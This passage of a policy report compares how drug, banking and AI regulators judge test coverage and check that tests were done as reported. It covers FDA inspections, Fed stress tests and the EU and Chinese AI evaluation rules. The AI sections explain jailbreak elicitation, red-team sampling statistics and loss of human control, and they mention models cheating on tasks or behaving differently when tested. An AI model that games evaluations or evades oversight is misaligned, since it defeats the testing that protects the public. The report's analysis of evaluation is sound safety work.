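E1 therefore lists reasons to ask for more testing, such as animal results that might suggest a delayed harm, or a related drug that might have caused one. ICH also wants more patients if the benefit is small, or if healthy people will take the drug to prevent a disease that most of them would never get. A smaller number may be acceptable when few people have the disease. In 2008, after a dispute over heart attacks among people taking the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, the FDA set a numerical limit for one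 harm. It asked sponsors of new diabetes drugs to rule out an 80% increase in cardiovascular risk before approval and a 30% increase afterwards, which meant studying thousands of patients.

In a sample of 84 new medicines for long-term use, about four in five met the E1 numbers. The typical long-term medicine was tested in about 2,300 patients, more than the minimum, but that lowers the upper limit on the rate of an unseen harm only to about one in 780.

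### Testing that continues after approval

E1 explicitly links trials to later monitoring. When regulators agreed on it, Japan accepted as few as 500 patients for some drugs because it also required companies to monitor those drugs after approval. With 500 patients, the upper limit on the rate of an unseen harm is about one in 170 instead of one in 500.

Other countries make the same trade to some degree. If a million people take a drug, a reaction that affects one in 10,000 will injure about 100 of them, enough for doctors to notice a pattern. American doctors and patients can report suspected reactions to the FDA, and companies must report serious, unexpected ones, as they must during trials. The agency also searches insurance claims and medical records through its Sentinel network. Since 2007 it has been able to order companies to run new safety studies after approval.

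Systems for reporting drug side effects are better at finding unusual injuries than common ones. Doctors noticed thalidomide's effects because missing limbs are rare in newborns. A drug that caused a few thousand extra heart attacks might produce almost no reports, since each doctor would see a familiar illness in an older patient. The reports also lack a reliable count of how many people took the drug, so the FDA cannot calculate how often it causes harm from them alone.

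Requiring trials of 30,000 patients for every new drug would delay useful treatments, make many too expensive to develop, and still miss harms that affect one person in 100,000. Surveillance after approval is a reasonable alternative, but it means that a drug's first customers take part in its safety testing, mostly without realizing it.

### Counting a bank's bad days

Bank supervisors have an easier problem in one respect, because a trading model makes a prediction that they can check every day. The model estimates a one-day loss, called value-at-risk, that the bank's trading losses should exceed on only 1% of days. If the estimate is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million, that day counts as an "exception". Backtesting means counting the exceptions over the past year.

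The Basel Committee uses 250 trading days, so a correct model would produce 2.5 exceptions on average. The bank counts exceptions twice, once using its actual results and once using the results it would have had without trading during the day, and the higher count applies. A day with missing data normally counts as an exception, so a bank can't lower its count by leaving out a bad result.

The count puts the model in one of three zones. If each day is independent and the true exception rate is *p*, the probability of exactly *k* exceptions is

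C(250, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. For a correct model, *p* is 0.01, and the probabilities of zero to four exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. They add up to about 89%. The same sum for a model with twice the permitted exception rate is about 44%. The table uses the probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

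| Zone | Exceptions | Correct model (1%) | Twice the permitted rate (2%) | Three times (3%) | Five times (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 19.0% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 80.5% |

The Committee, which now calls the middle zone "amber", says there is a small chance of wrongly accepting a bad model in the green zone. That is fair for a model with five times the permitted rate, but a model with twice the rate passes almost as often as it fails. The practical damage may be modest, because the second model's estimates would be only about 12% too low if daily profits and losses followed a normal distribution. Real markets have more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts, so the error could be larger.

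A stricter threshold would catch more bad models but also reject more good ones. If a single exception were enough to fail, 92% of correct models would fail. More data would reduce both errors. Over 1,000 days, a similar test could pass more than 90% of correct models and only about 10% of those with twice the permitted rate of exceptions. But supervisors would have to wait four years for the result, and by then the bank would probably have changed both the model and the portfolio.

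### What the zones cost

A bank that uses its own model must multiply the model's measure of risk by a set factor to find how much capital it needs. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets the factor at 1.5 in the green zone. The factor rises to 1.70 with five exceptions and 1.92 with nine, adding 13% to 28% to that part of the requirement. In the red zone the factor is 2, a third higher than in the green zone, and the supervisor may ban the model instead.

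The three zones date from the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996), which used factors of 3 to 4 but the same increase of a third in the red zone. A bank in the yellow zone had to prove that its model was sound to avoid an increase. For example, it could show that an exception came from an unusual market movement and not from a programming error. In the red zone the increase was almost automatic. Like drug law, this approach counts uncertainty against the firm, but the penalty is graduated and the business can continue.

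Supervisors also test each trading desk separately. A desk loses the right to use its model for capital if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. The first limit is generous, since by the Committee's probabilities a model with five times the intended exception rate would stay within it about 52% of the time.

A second desk-level test checks more directly whether the model covers the right kinds of failure. Each day the bank compares the profit or loss calculated by its risk model with the figure from the more detailed system it uses to value its trades. If the figures don't match closely enough over 250 days, the model may have left out something that affects prices, such as the gap between two interest rates, and the desk must use the regulators' standard formula instead. The test can reveal a missing risk even in a year when the omission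 caused no large loss, provided the missing factor moved at least slightly.

Backtesting also counts exceptions without regard to their size. A loss of twice the estimate normally has the same effect on the zone as a loss $1 above it, although in 1996 the Committee told supervisors to worry more about larger losses. The test also covers only the past year, so a model that would fail in a financial crisis can go through a calm year with no exceptions.

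### A recession on paper

Stress tests were created for conditions absent from the recent past. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Barr (2025) recalls that the US government first used one on the country's largest banks in 2009, when the financial crisis had destroyed confidence in them. Michael Barr worked at the Treasury then and is now a governor of the Federal Reserve, which runs the tests each year.

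The Fed writes a scenario for a severe recession and collects detailed data on each bank's loans and investments. It then uses its own models to estimate each bank's income and losses over about two years, so a bank cannot pass just by using an optimistic model. In the scenario for the 2026 test of 32 banks, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

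The result normally helps set how much capital the bank must hold. If a bank's capital falls from 12% of its risk-weighted assets to 8% in the scenario, and its planned dividends for a year are 0.5%, its "stress capital buffer" would be 4.5%. The bank must hold this on top of the basic minimum, which is also 4.5%, and the biggest banks have a further surcharge. The buffer is never below 2.5%. A bank that dips into it can keep lending, but faces limits on dividends and executives' bonuses.

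A stress test can expose a danger that backtesting would miss, such as a large portfolio of office loans that has performed well for years. But the Fed has to include that danger in the test scenario. A scenario in which interest rates fall during a recession would reveal little about a bank that would fail if rates rose quickly.

Good results are also hard to interpret, because the banks may have become safer or the test may have become easier. American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* reports that in 2025 the banks' combined capital ratio fell by 1.8 percentage points in the scenario, compared with 2.8 points the year before, and that no bank failed. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the 2026 fall was the smallest since the Fed reformed the tests in 2020.

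### Whether banks should see the test in advance

For years the Fed described its models only in general terms, so a bank could not calculate its own result. Banks complained that their capital requirements changed sharply from year to year for reasons they could not predict or challenge. In December 2024 the Fed said it would revise the process, and banking groups sued it the same month.

On October 24, 2025, the Fed proposed publishing its models and inviting public comment on them, later material changes and each year's scenarios. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, supported the changes but regretted that it had taken a lawsuit to prompt them. Bowman criticized the limited transparency, unreasonable swings in results and lack of a meaningful appeal. Waller (2025) added in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public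 Accountability* that the Fed should explain how it calculates a legal requirement and that outside criticism could improve the models.

Barr (2025), who cast the only vote against the proposals, warned in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that the test could become an "ossified exercise" offering "illusory comfort". The main fear was that banks would game it. Suppose the published model assumes that a certain kind of business loan will lose 2% in a recession, when the real figure would be 6%. Banks could move money into those loans and lower their measured losses while becoming riskier. If many banks did this, they would all share a weakness that the Fed's test could not detect.

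In a statement that April, Barr had also warned that public comments could become a "one-way ratchet" (Federal Reserve, 2025). Banks have reason to point out where the models overstate their losses, but little reason to mention where the models understate them. Other people can comment too, though few have a bank's data or as much money at stake.

Both sides have a point, because the Fed uses the same test to set capital requirements and to uncover unknown weaknesses. A secret formula is hard to defend when it determines how much capital a company must hold, and errors in it could last for years because nobody outside the Fed could find them. But the test loses much of its value for uncovering weaknesses if banks can prepare for it. A bank can change its portfolio in weeks, while a drug sponsor that knows exactly how a rat study works still cannot change what its molecule does to a rat, so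 drug regulators rarely face this problem with animal studies.

### What the Fed decided

In February 2026 the Fed adopted that year's scenarios with few changes. It also froze the banks' stress capital buffers until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comments (Federal Reserve, 2026). The June results therefore didn't affect the buffers. A Federal Reserve staff memo reported that the final scenarios had smaller shocks to some securities and commodities than the Fed had first proposed, which fits Barr's warning. But one such change doesn't show that the tests will keep getting easier, because the original shocks might have been too large.

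The Fed's board approved the final stress test rules six to one on September 30 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will now seek comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two sudden market shocks instead of one, and the worse result will count. The second shock widens the range of failures the test can reveal and partly offsets the risk that banks will prepare for only one.

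From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's results over two years. It expects the reforms to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A reduction of that size is plausible because replacing the older of two results with a new one moves the average by only half the difference between them. Averaging also slows the response to real danger. If a bank's projected loss jumped from 3% to 5%, the average would be 4% in the first year, so the bank would add only half the extra capital that the new result alone would require.

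Barr again voted no. He would instead stop using the stress test to set capital requirements, so that the Fed could vary the scenarios and search for weaknesses without giving banks a formula to aim at. According to Banking Dive, he acknowledged that capital requirements would then reflect each bank's own risks less closely, and proposed making up for this with individual requirements. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, called the approach "poor policy" because it would abandon the move towards transparency.

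Separating the two purposes would probably make the test better at finding new weaknesses, but banks could face individual requirements that depend more on supervisors' judgement and are just as hard to challenge. The Fed could also keep the published test for setting capital and add unpublished scenarios whose results don't automatically change a bank's requirement, but supervisors would need to be willing to act on a bad result.

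## How coverage is judged for AI models

China sets a minimum number of test questions and a pass mark. The EU sets neither and expects developers to look for the worst risks with rigorous, up-to-date methods. An official can check China's quota by counting, but a model can pass while failing every question about a particular danger. The EU's approach can adapt to each model, but developers largely decide how much testing is enough.

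### China's 31 risks

China's quota comes from the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for chatbots and other generative AI services that companies offer to the public. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

It lists 31 risks. Eight involve content that violates "socialist core values", such as inciting separatism or promoting terrorism, and nine are forms of discrimination. Another 12 are commercial violations and harms to other people's rights, such as leaking trade secrets or defaming someone. The last two are badly wrong answers and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

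The company builds three banks of questions and draws random samples from them:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum per risk or topic | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Might produce unsafe content | 2,000 | 50 for 17 risks, 20 for the other 14 | 1,000 | 90% of answers acceptable |
| Model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each of 17 risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Model should answer | 500 | 20 for each topic | 300 | At most 5% refused |

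The third bank covers topics such as Chinese history, religion and health, so a model can't pass by refusing everything. For the first bank, people grade one sample of 1,000 answers and software grades another, and the model has to reach 90% on both. The company must update the banks at least once a month.

If a sample of 1,000 questions is spread evenly over the 31 risks, each risk gets 32 or 33 questions. A model could give an unacceptable answer to every question about one risk and still score about 97%. It could fail every question about three risks and still pass with just over 90%.

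The standard has no separate pass mark for each risk. Its minimum question counts apply to the bank, so a random sample might include only about ten questions on a risk that has 20 in a bank of 2,000. A model that failed every question on nine such risks but answered all the others acceptably would usually pass. The bank needs at least 20 questions on some risks, including endangering someone's physical or mental health, and at least 50 on others, including harming the national image.

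The refusal test narrows this gap for 17 of the risks. If its 300 questions were spread evenly across those risks, a model that failed to refuse any of the questions on one risk would score about 94% and fail. But a company could include only the minimum 20 questions on that risk, and the model would probably score about 96% and pass. The other 14 risks need not appear in the refusal test.

A pass mark for each risk would help, but it would need more questions. With 32 questions per risk, even a model that gave acceptable answers 95% of the time on every risk would have about a 90% chance of scoring below 90% on at least one of them by bad luck. A few hundred questions per risk would mostly solve this.

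The quota measures average performance well. A model that gave unacceptable answers to 12% of such questions would pass no more than about 3% of the time. But the company writes the questions, and the standard suggests using risky questions to improve a model and then retesting it. A company that reused those questions in its official test might show only that the model had learned them. CSET, which published the English translation, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

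An average is also the wrong measure for the most severe harms. A model that refused 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon could still do enormous damage by answering the other 1%. The list of 31 risks does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI.

### The EU's four risks

Those dangers are the focus of the EU's Code of Practice. In Appendix 1.4, the European Commission names four risks that every signatory must assess:

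- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, they write scenarios of how the harm could happen, and these scenarios largely determine what they test. A developer that imagined only untrained people trying to make a pathogen might never check how much its model helps a professional biologist. The Code calls for an "appropriate" number of scenarios but doesn't specify how many that is.

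Appendix 3.1 requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result is accurate under the test conditions, which might require a large enough sample and keeping the test questions out of the model's training data. It has external validity if the result is a good guide to what the model will do elsewhere. For example, a model that breaks into a practice network with no defenders might fail to break into a bank. A test is reproducible if other people can get consistent results with the same data and methods.

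Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. Developers must at least match the skill of the misusers in their scenarios and give the model the tools it is likely to have in use. A model that fails a hacking task on its first try might succeed with a code editor and ten more attempts. Under China's quota, by contrast, a question an amateur typed once would count the same as one an expert spent a week refining.

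Under Appendix 3.3, developers must also attack their own safeguards. They might try jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) or extra training that removes the refusals. The more a developer relies on a safeguard to judge a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly the developer must test it.

These requirements address weaknesses that a larger question bank would not fix, but they set no limit on acceptable risk. Developers can even express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate". *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) argues that no major AI framework defines acceptable risk in numbers or gives a technical way to verify it. China's 90% pass mark is a partial exception, although it applies to a chosen set of questions, not actual use.

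Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set a maximum failure rate and the range of conditions it covers, then use statistical tests to check each system against it. They take the idea from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Random testing alone could not confirm a rate that low, because by the rule of three it would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Aviation regulators can also examine how engineers designed and checked each part of the software, but a language model learns its behaviour from data, so it has no comparable design to inspect. Levy and Perl's method measures failures under random disturbances, and they acknowledge that it does not cover deliberate attacks.

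### Who decides what is "state of the art"

The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond "best practice". It defines best practice as the methods that developers accept as the best available. If most developers tested badly, best practice would be a low standard, and a regulator would have to look to outside researchers for a higher one.

The developer is the first to judge what counts as state of the art. It must keep a justification for its choice and show it to the AI Office on request. The office can reject the justification, and the developer can challenge any fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

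Precedents have had little time to develop. The AI Office sent developers its first formal information requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also sought experts' advice on how to evaluate these models, in the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the AI Office has to enforce definitions it has little power over. Developers decide what "safe" means, which results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and Martino Lena argues that they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them.

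The rule for when to stop testing matters because one developer might stop after a single day of attacks that finds nothing, while another continues until two weeks pass without a new finding, and both could report that they found nothing serious. Martino Lena somewhat understates what the AI Office can learn about this, since the Code tells signatories to keep track of "key decisions" and provide them on request. But the office has to know to ask, and the public may never see the answer.

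### When a model can borrow an older model's result

The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models, which lets a developer skip external testing, applies to each risk separately. A new chatbot could qualify for the exemption on cyberattacks but still need full testing for manipulation. The developer must have a good understanding of the older model used for comparison and no reason to think that model's risk is unacceptable. It must also allow a safety margin for errors in the comparison.

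The exemption depends partly on quick benchmarks, which can miss new dangers. Two models with the same scores could have different rare faults, because a change that fixes one weakness in a safeguard may create another. Small increases in risk could also add up if the AI Office let developers compare each new model with the previous exempt one.

If the older model later turns out not to be a safe comparison, the developer has six months to find another or do the testing it skipped. The new model can stay on sale during that time unless the developer or the AI Office concludes that the new model's risk is unacceptable.

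### Rare faults in a large market

If one prompt in 10,000 triggers a dangerous fault, a test of 1,000 random prompts has about a 9.5% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). If users then send the model a million prompts a day, they will trigger the fault about 100 times a day.

| Rate of the fault | Chance that 1,000 random prompts reveal it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance | Failures per million uses |
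|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 29,956 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 299,572 | 10 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same calculation to show that eight widely used sets of test questions are too small to detect rare harms reliably. The largest has 2,100 questions and would miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 prompts about 81% of the time. But seven of the eight are large enough to have a 95% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 100 prompts, so a clean result on those seven is good evidence against common failures.

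Kaur also shows how a regulator could choose the number of prompts by comparing two possibilities: the model fails at a given rate, or at half that rate, which the regulator would accept. Suppose the regulator considers both equally likely and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. A test with no failures should then make the higher rate 100 times less likely relative to the lower one. This would take 915 prompts if the higher rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. A regulator using this method would have to state how it weighs safety against delay, whereas it could choose a round number such as 1,000 without doing so.

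These figures are calculated as if each prompt were a separate test, but many question sets contain reworded versions of the same question. A model that refuses one version will often refuse the others for the same reason. If questions come in groups of 25 and results within each group have a modest correlation of 0.1, statisticians divide the total by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. By that rough correction, 1,000 questions give about as much information as 294 unrelated ones.

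The test questions may also differ from what users ask. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real questions to chatbots. The prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. The difference is partly deliberate, because ordinary users rarely ask for dangerous help. But without a public collection of real attacks, nobody can check how well the prompts represent those either, so a test's failure rate can't be converted directly into a failure rate in use.

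### Misusers don't sample at random

A person who wants dangerous help can keep trying. If a jailbreak works 1% of the time, a tester who tries it once will probably record a refusal, but a misuser who tries it 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to account for this. They estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, rather than recording whether it did. They then used the pattern among the ten most successful prompts in a small test to predict how effective the best prompt in a much larger group would be. The method relies on extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

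Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is a large margin for a safety decision, but a tester who only counted successful prompts might have seen none and learned much less. The method assumes that the larger group contains the same kinds of prompts as the test, so it would not predict the success of a new kind of jailbreak.

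A skilled attacker also learns from each reply, so the number of prompts is a poor measure of effort. Kaur argues that 100 prompts in one such campaign count as a single trial, because each depends on the answers before it. A second trial would require someone else to start again without knowing what the first attacker had learned.

One good adversarial campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a campaign has a 90% chance of breaking an unsafe model and a 10% chance of breaking an acceptable one. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence about a fault that occurs once in 1,000. But if the campaign would also break 85% of acceptable models, a clean result lowers the odds by only a third. A regulator therefore needs to know how often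 a developer's attacks would break acceptable models, as well as how often they break unsafe ones.

Regulators need a large random sample to estimate how often ordinary users will run into a problem, and a determined search for failures to show whether someone who wants to cause harm is likely to succeed. Both tests can make a model look safer than it is if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

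### A product that changes after the test

A drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval, but a developer can retrain an AI model, let it use a web browser or give it more time to reason. Each change can create failures that earlier tests could not have revealed.

The Code requires developers to update their model report when a change seriously weakens their case that the risks are acceptable. If a developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the changed model. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. China's standard requires a company to repeat its safety assessment after important updates.

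Both rules work best for changes that the developer controls. Other companies can connect a model to their own databases, payment systems or machinery, and the developer may learn about a dangerous combination only after something goes wrong. The Code treats new uses as a possible reason to update the report, so developers need a way to find out about them.

### What access and time allow testers to find

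Testers who can only type prompts and read the replies have to wait for a rare failure to appear. If they can also see how likely the model is to choose each possible next word, they can calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer even if the model never gives it. Jones and colleagues calculated probabilities this way in most of their experiments.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside testers, each adding to the one before it.

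| Level | What testers can do | What they learn from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model, including versions with fewer safeguards, and read its reasoning | Outline of the training data, the safeguards and the developer's own results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | See word probabilities and train the model on their own data | How the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
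| AL3 | Inspect and change the model's internal calculations | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

They match AL1 to the Code's term "best practice" and AL2 to "state of the art", and place AL3 beyond both. The AI Office doesn't have to accept this reading, but it can use the taxonomy to ask for something more specific than "adequate" access.

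In practice, testers have often had less time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they must rely on existing tests. Giving testers more information doesn't solve this problem if they don't have time to read it.

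Testers with more access could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and longer tests take up the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The developer might also change the model during the 20 days, so the results would be for a version it never sells. Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide AL2 today with secure connections and confidentiality agreements.

Their argument draws on earlier research and developers' public reports. They did not run an experiment that gave similar teams different levels of access and counted the flaws each team found. The evidence supports the view that testers find more flaws with better access, but it doesn't show how many more they would find with a third week or a look inside the model. Such an experiment would help regulators that have to choose a minimum level of access.

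### What developers disclose

Developers' public reports often leave out the details readers need to judge coverage. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had published about elicitation with Appendix 3.2 of the Code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described techniques such as giving the model tools or several attempts at a task. Google DeepMind, for example, allowed 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. The institute found no mention of elicitation for the models it examined from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

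The reports also cover different subjects. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of model documentation, found that xAI's report on Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and information with both harmful and harmless uses. Anthropic's report on Claude 4.5 also described simulated hacking exercises and attempts by the model to cheat on its tasks, so a reader couldn't tell from the two reports which model was safer.

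Even a specific result can be hard to interpret. A model that outscores professional virologists is much more alarming than one that outscores biology students. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns that developers may say a model scored "above human average" without explaining how expert the humans were.

In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one measure of harmful behaviour that gave exact numbers of both failures and tests. None of the documents gave enough information to correct for related prompts. The review included Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a 2023 model that gave a harmful answer to four of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, but the report did not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640, which is closer to what a user would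 want to know.

A developer that publishes few details may still have tested well. Under the Code, the AI Office should receive all the relevant results and an explanation of how the developer drew out the model's abilities and scored the answers. But the office may struggle to compare developers. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from an AI policy research group, finds that developers use different methods and human comparisons to test for biological risks, and report the results in different formats.

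Developers could easily and safely publish some of the missing information. For example, if a developer reported no harmful answers to 520 unrelated prompts, readers could calculate that the true rate on such prompts was probably below one in 174, without seeing any of the prompts.

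## How regulators check that the tests were done as reported

An FDA inspector can enter a clinic that tested a new drug and compare the sponsor's figures with patients' medical charts. US bank examiners have similar access to a bank's records and staff. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and run its own tests on a general-purpose model, but the articles that give it these powers do not mention entering a developer's offices. In Illinois, an auditor hired by the developer will do the checking from 2028.

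| | FDA | US bank examiners | EU AI Office | Illinois auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test records | Can read and copy | Can read and copy | Can request | Can read, perhaps without copying |
| Entry to premises | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | On the developer's terms |
| After a bad finding | Can reject the data or the drug | Can order repairs and seek fines | Can seek fines, restrictions or a recall | Recommends changes, and the state can sue |

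### From a reported result to a patient's chart

Suppose a sponsor tells the FDA that patient 14 had normal liver function in week 12 of a trial. An inspector can ask the clinic for the source records, which are the patient's chart and the laboratory's original printout, and check them against the sponsor's report. The inspector also checks that the patient existed, met the conditions for joining the trial and agreed to take part. Sometimes a chart records a side effect that the clinic never reported to the sponsor. This is the most important kind of discrepancy in a safety test, because a reviewer could not find it in the application.

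The FDA also inspects sponsors, animal-testing laboratories and contract research organizations, which run studies for sponsors. If an animal-testing laboratory refuses to let inspectors in, the agency can refuse to consider its study. Laboratories that compare a generic drug with the brand-name version must keep samples of both for at least five years, so that inspectors can later confirm what the volunteers took. The FDA introduced this rule after discovering in 1989 that some manufacturers had tested the brand-name drug and passed it off as their own.

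As an exception, inspectors don't normally read the findings of an animal laboratory's own quality assurance unit, though they can demand written confirmation that the unit did its inspections. The FDA wanted the units to record problems candidly, which they might not do if every note could become evidence against their employer.

The main weakness is that inspectors visit few trial sites. The inspector general of the US health department estimated in 2007 that the FDA had inspected about 1% of them between 2000 and 2005. If one of a trial's 100 sites invented its data, inspectors who visited four sites at random would have a 4% chance of visiting that one. They improve those odds by choosing sites that enrolled many patients or reported unusual results.

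At the end of a visit, the inspector lists any significant problems on a document called Form FDA 483. The agency later gives the inspection one of three grades:

- **No action indicated:** The inspector found nothing that needs correcting.
- **Voluntary action indicated:** The site broke some rules, but the FDA leaves it to fix them.
- **Official action indicated:** The violations are serious enough for the FDA to step in, for example with a warning letter.

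After a serious finding, reviewers can exclude the site's data and send inspectors to the trial's other sites.

### The laboratory that replaced its dead rats

Until the mid-1970s the FDA generally accepted animal laboratories' final reports without looking at the original data. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), a contractor near Chicago, did perhaps a third of all US toxicology testing, for makers of drugs, pesticides and household chemicals. In 1976 Adrian Gross, an FDA pathologist, became suspicious of IBT's rat study of the painkiller naproxen and went to see the records.

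Gross and later investigators found that IBT's staff had replaced dead animals with live ones without recording the change, and had reported results of tests that nobody performed. Workers called one room "the Swamp" because a faulty watering system drenched the cages and killed so many rodents. Technicians wrote "TBD/TDA" beside some animals, which meant the bodies were too badly decomposed to examine. Government reviewers audited 867 IBT studies and judged 618 (71%) invalid. In 1983 a jury convicted three former IBT officials of fraud.

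The FDA had also found serious faults in studies by the drug company G.D. Searle. It proposed the Good Laboratory Practice rules in November 1976, and they took effect in June 1979. Laboratories must keep their raw data, and staff must sign and date each entry and make corrections without hiding the original. A determined fraudster can still get around these rules, but has to invent a consistent set of daily records instead of one false report.

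Many of the products that IBT had tested stayed on sale while companies repeated the studies. Naproxen's maker supplied new ones, and the drug is still widely used. A fraudulent safety study does not show that a product is dangerous, but it leaves regulators without that study's evidence of safety when people may already be using the product.

### Generic drugs with invented data

Regulators faced the same problem more recently with two Indian contract research organizations, Synchron Research Services and Panexcell Clinical Lab. Both tested generic drugs by giving volunteers the generic and the original and comparing how much of each reached the blood. FDA staff carried out inspections and analyzed the volunteers' data, and found pairs of supposedly different people whose blood levels of the drug rose and fell almost identically. In September 2021 the agency announced that both had created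 false data.

The FDA told drug companies to repeat the studies elsewhere. It changed the rating of generics it had already approved based on these data to "BX", which means there is too little evidence that they are equivalent to the brand-name drug. It did not immediately withdraw them, so doctors could still prescribe them, but it no longer recommended that pharmacists substitute them for the brand-name drug. In May 2022, European regulators went further and recommended suspending about 100 generics that relied on Synchron's work.

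In a larger case that followed, Spanish inspectors found irregularities at Synapse Labs, another Indian contractor, and the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending more than 400 generics unless their makers had other evidence. Countries could delay a suspension for up to two years if patients depended on the medicine. One contractor's bad data can therefore affect hundreds of products, and when regulators discover it, they may have to choose between leaving drugs with doubtful evidence on the market and causing a shortage.

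The FDA's analysis worked because reviewers had each volunteer's measurements. Someone inventing a study can easily produce a believable average, but it is much harder to make dozens of people's measurements vary as real ones do.

### What medical journals left out

Doctors who read about a trial may never learn that inspectors found problems with it. Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, examined FDA inspections from 1998 to 2013 for *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015). He identified 57 published trials in which inspectors had found significant violations at one or more sites. In 22 of them, the problems included false information.

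Only three of the 78 journal articles that came from these trials mentioned the violations. Seife found no later corrections, retractions or expressions of concern that acknowledged them. One of the trials compared the blood thinner rivaroxaban with an older drug. Inspectors found serious problems at eight of the 16 sites they examined, and the FDA decided that the whole trial was unreliable. The agency approved the drug based on other trials, but the journal article about the unreliable trial did not mention what the inspectors had found.

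The study doesn't show how common such violations are, because Seife could include only trials that were identifiable from heavily redacted FDA documents. A violation at one site might also make little difference to a trial's overall result, but readers can't judge that unless they know about it. In these cases the regulator found the violations but the public record wasn't corrected, which is a risk in any system where officials see more than they publish.

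### Examiners inside a bank

The law lets examiners of national banks look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Obstructing a bank examination is a crime. Most banks get a full examination at least every 12 months, or every 18 months if they are smaller and in good condition. Teams of examiners work at the largest banks all year.

An examiner checking a model that predicts mortgage defaults might read the validators' report, question the developers, and trace a sample of the model's data back to the original loan files. Tracing the data resembles the FDA's comparison of reported results with patients' charts. It can reveal that the bank entered borrowers' incomes incorrectly, which a validator working only from the finished dataset could miss.

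An examiner cannot do this for every model, so much of the checking falls to the bank's internal auditors. Under SR 26-2, they are not generally expected to repeat the validation, so they might check that the list of models is complete, or that someone fixed the flaws validators found. The auditors normally report to a committee of the bank's board, so the managers who built the model have less power to suppress a finding.

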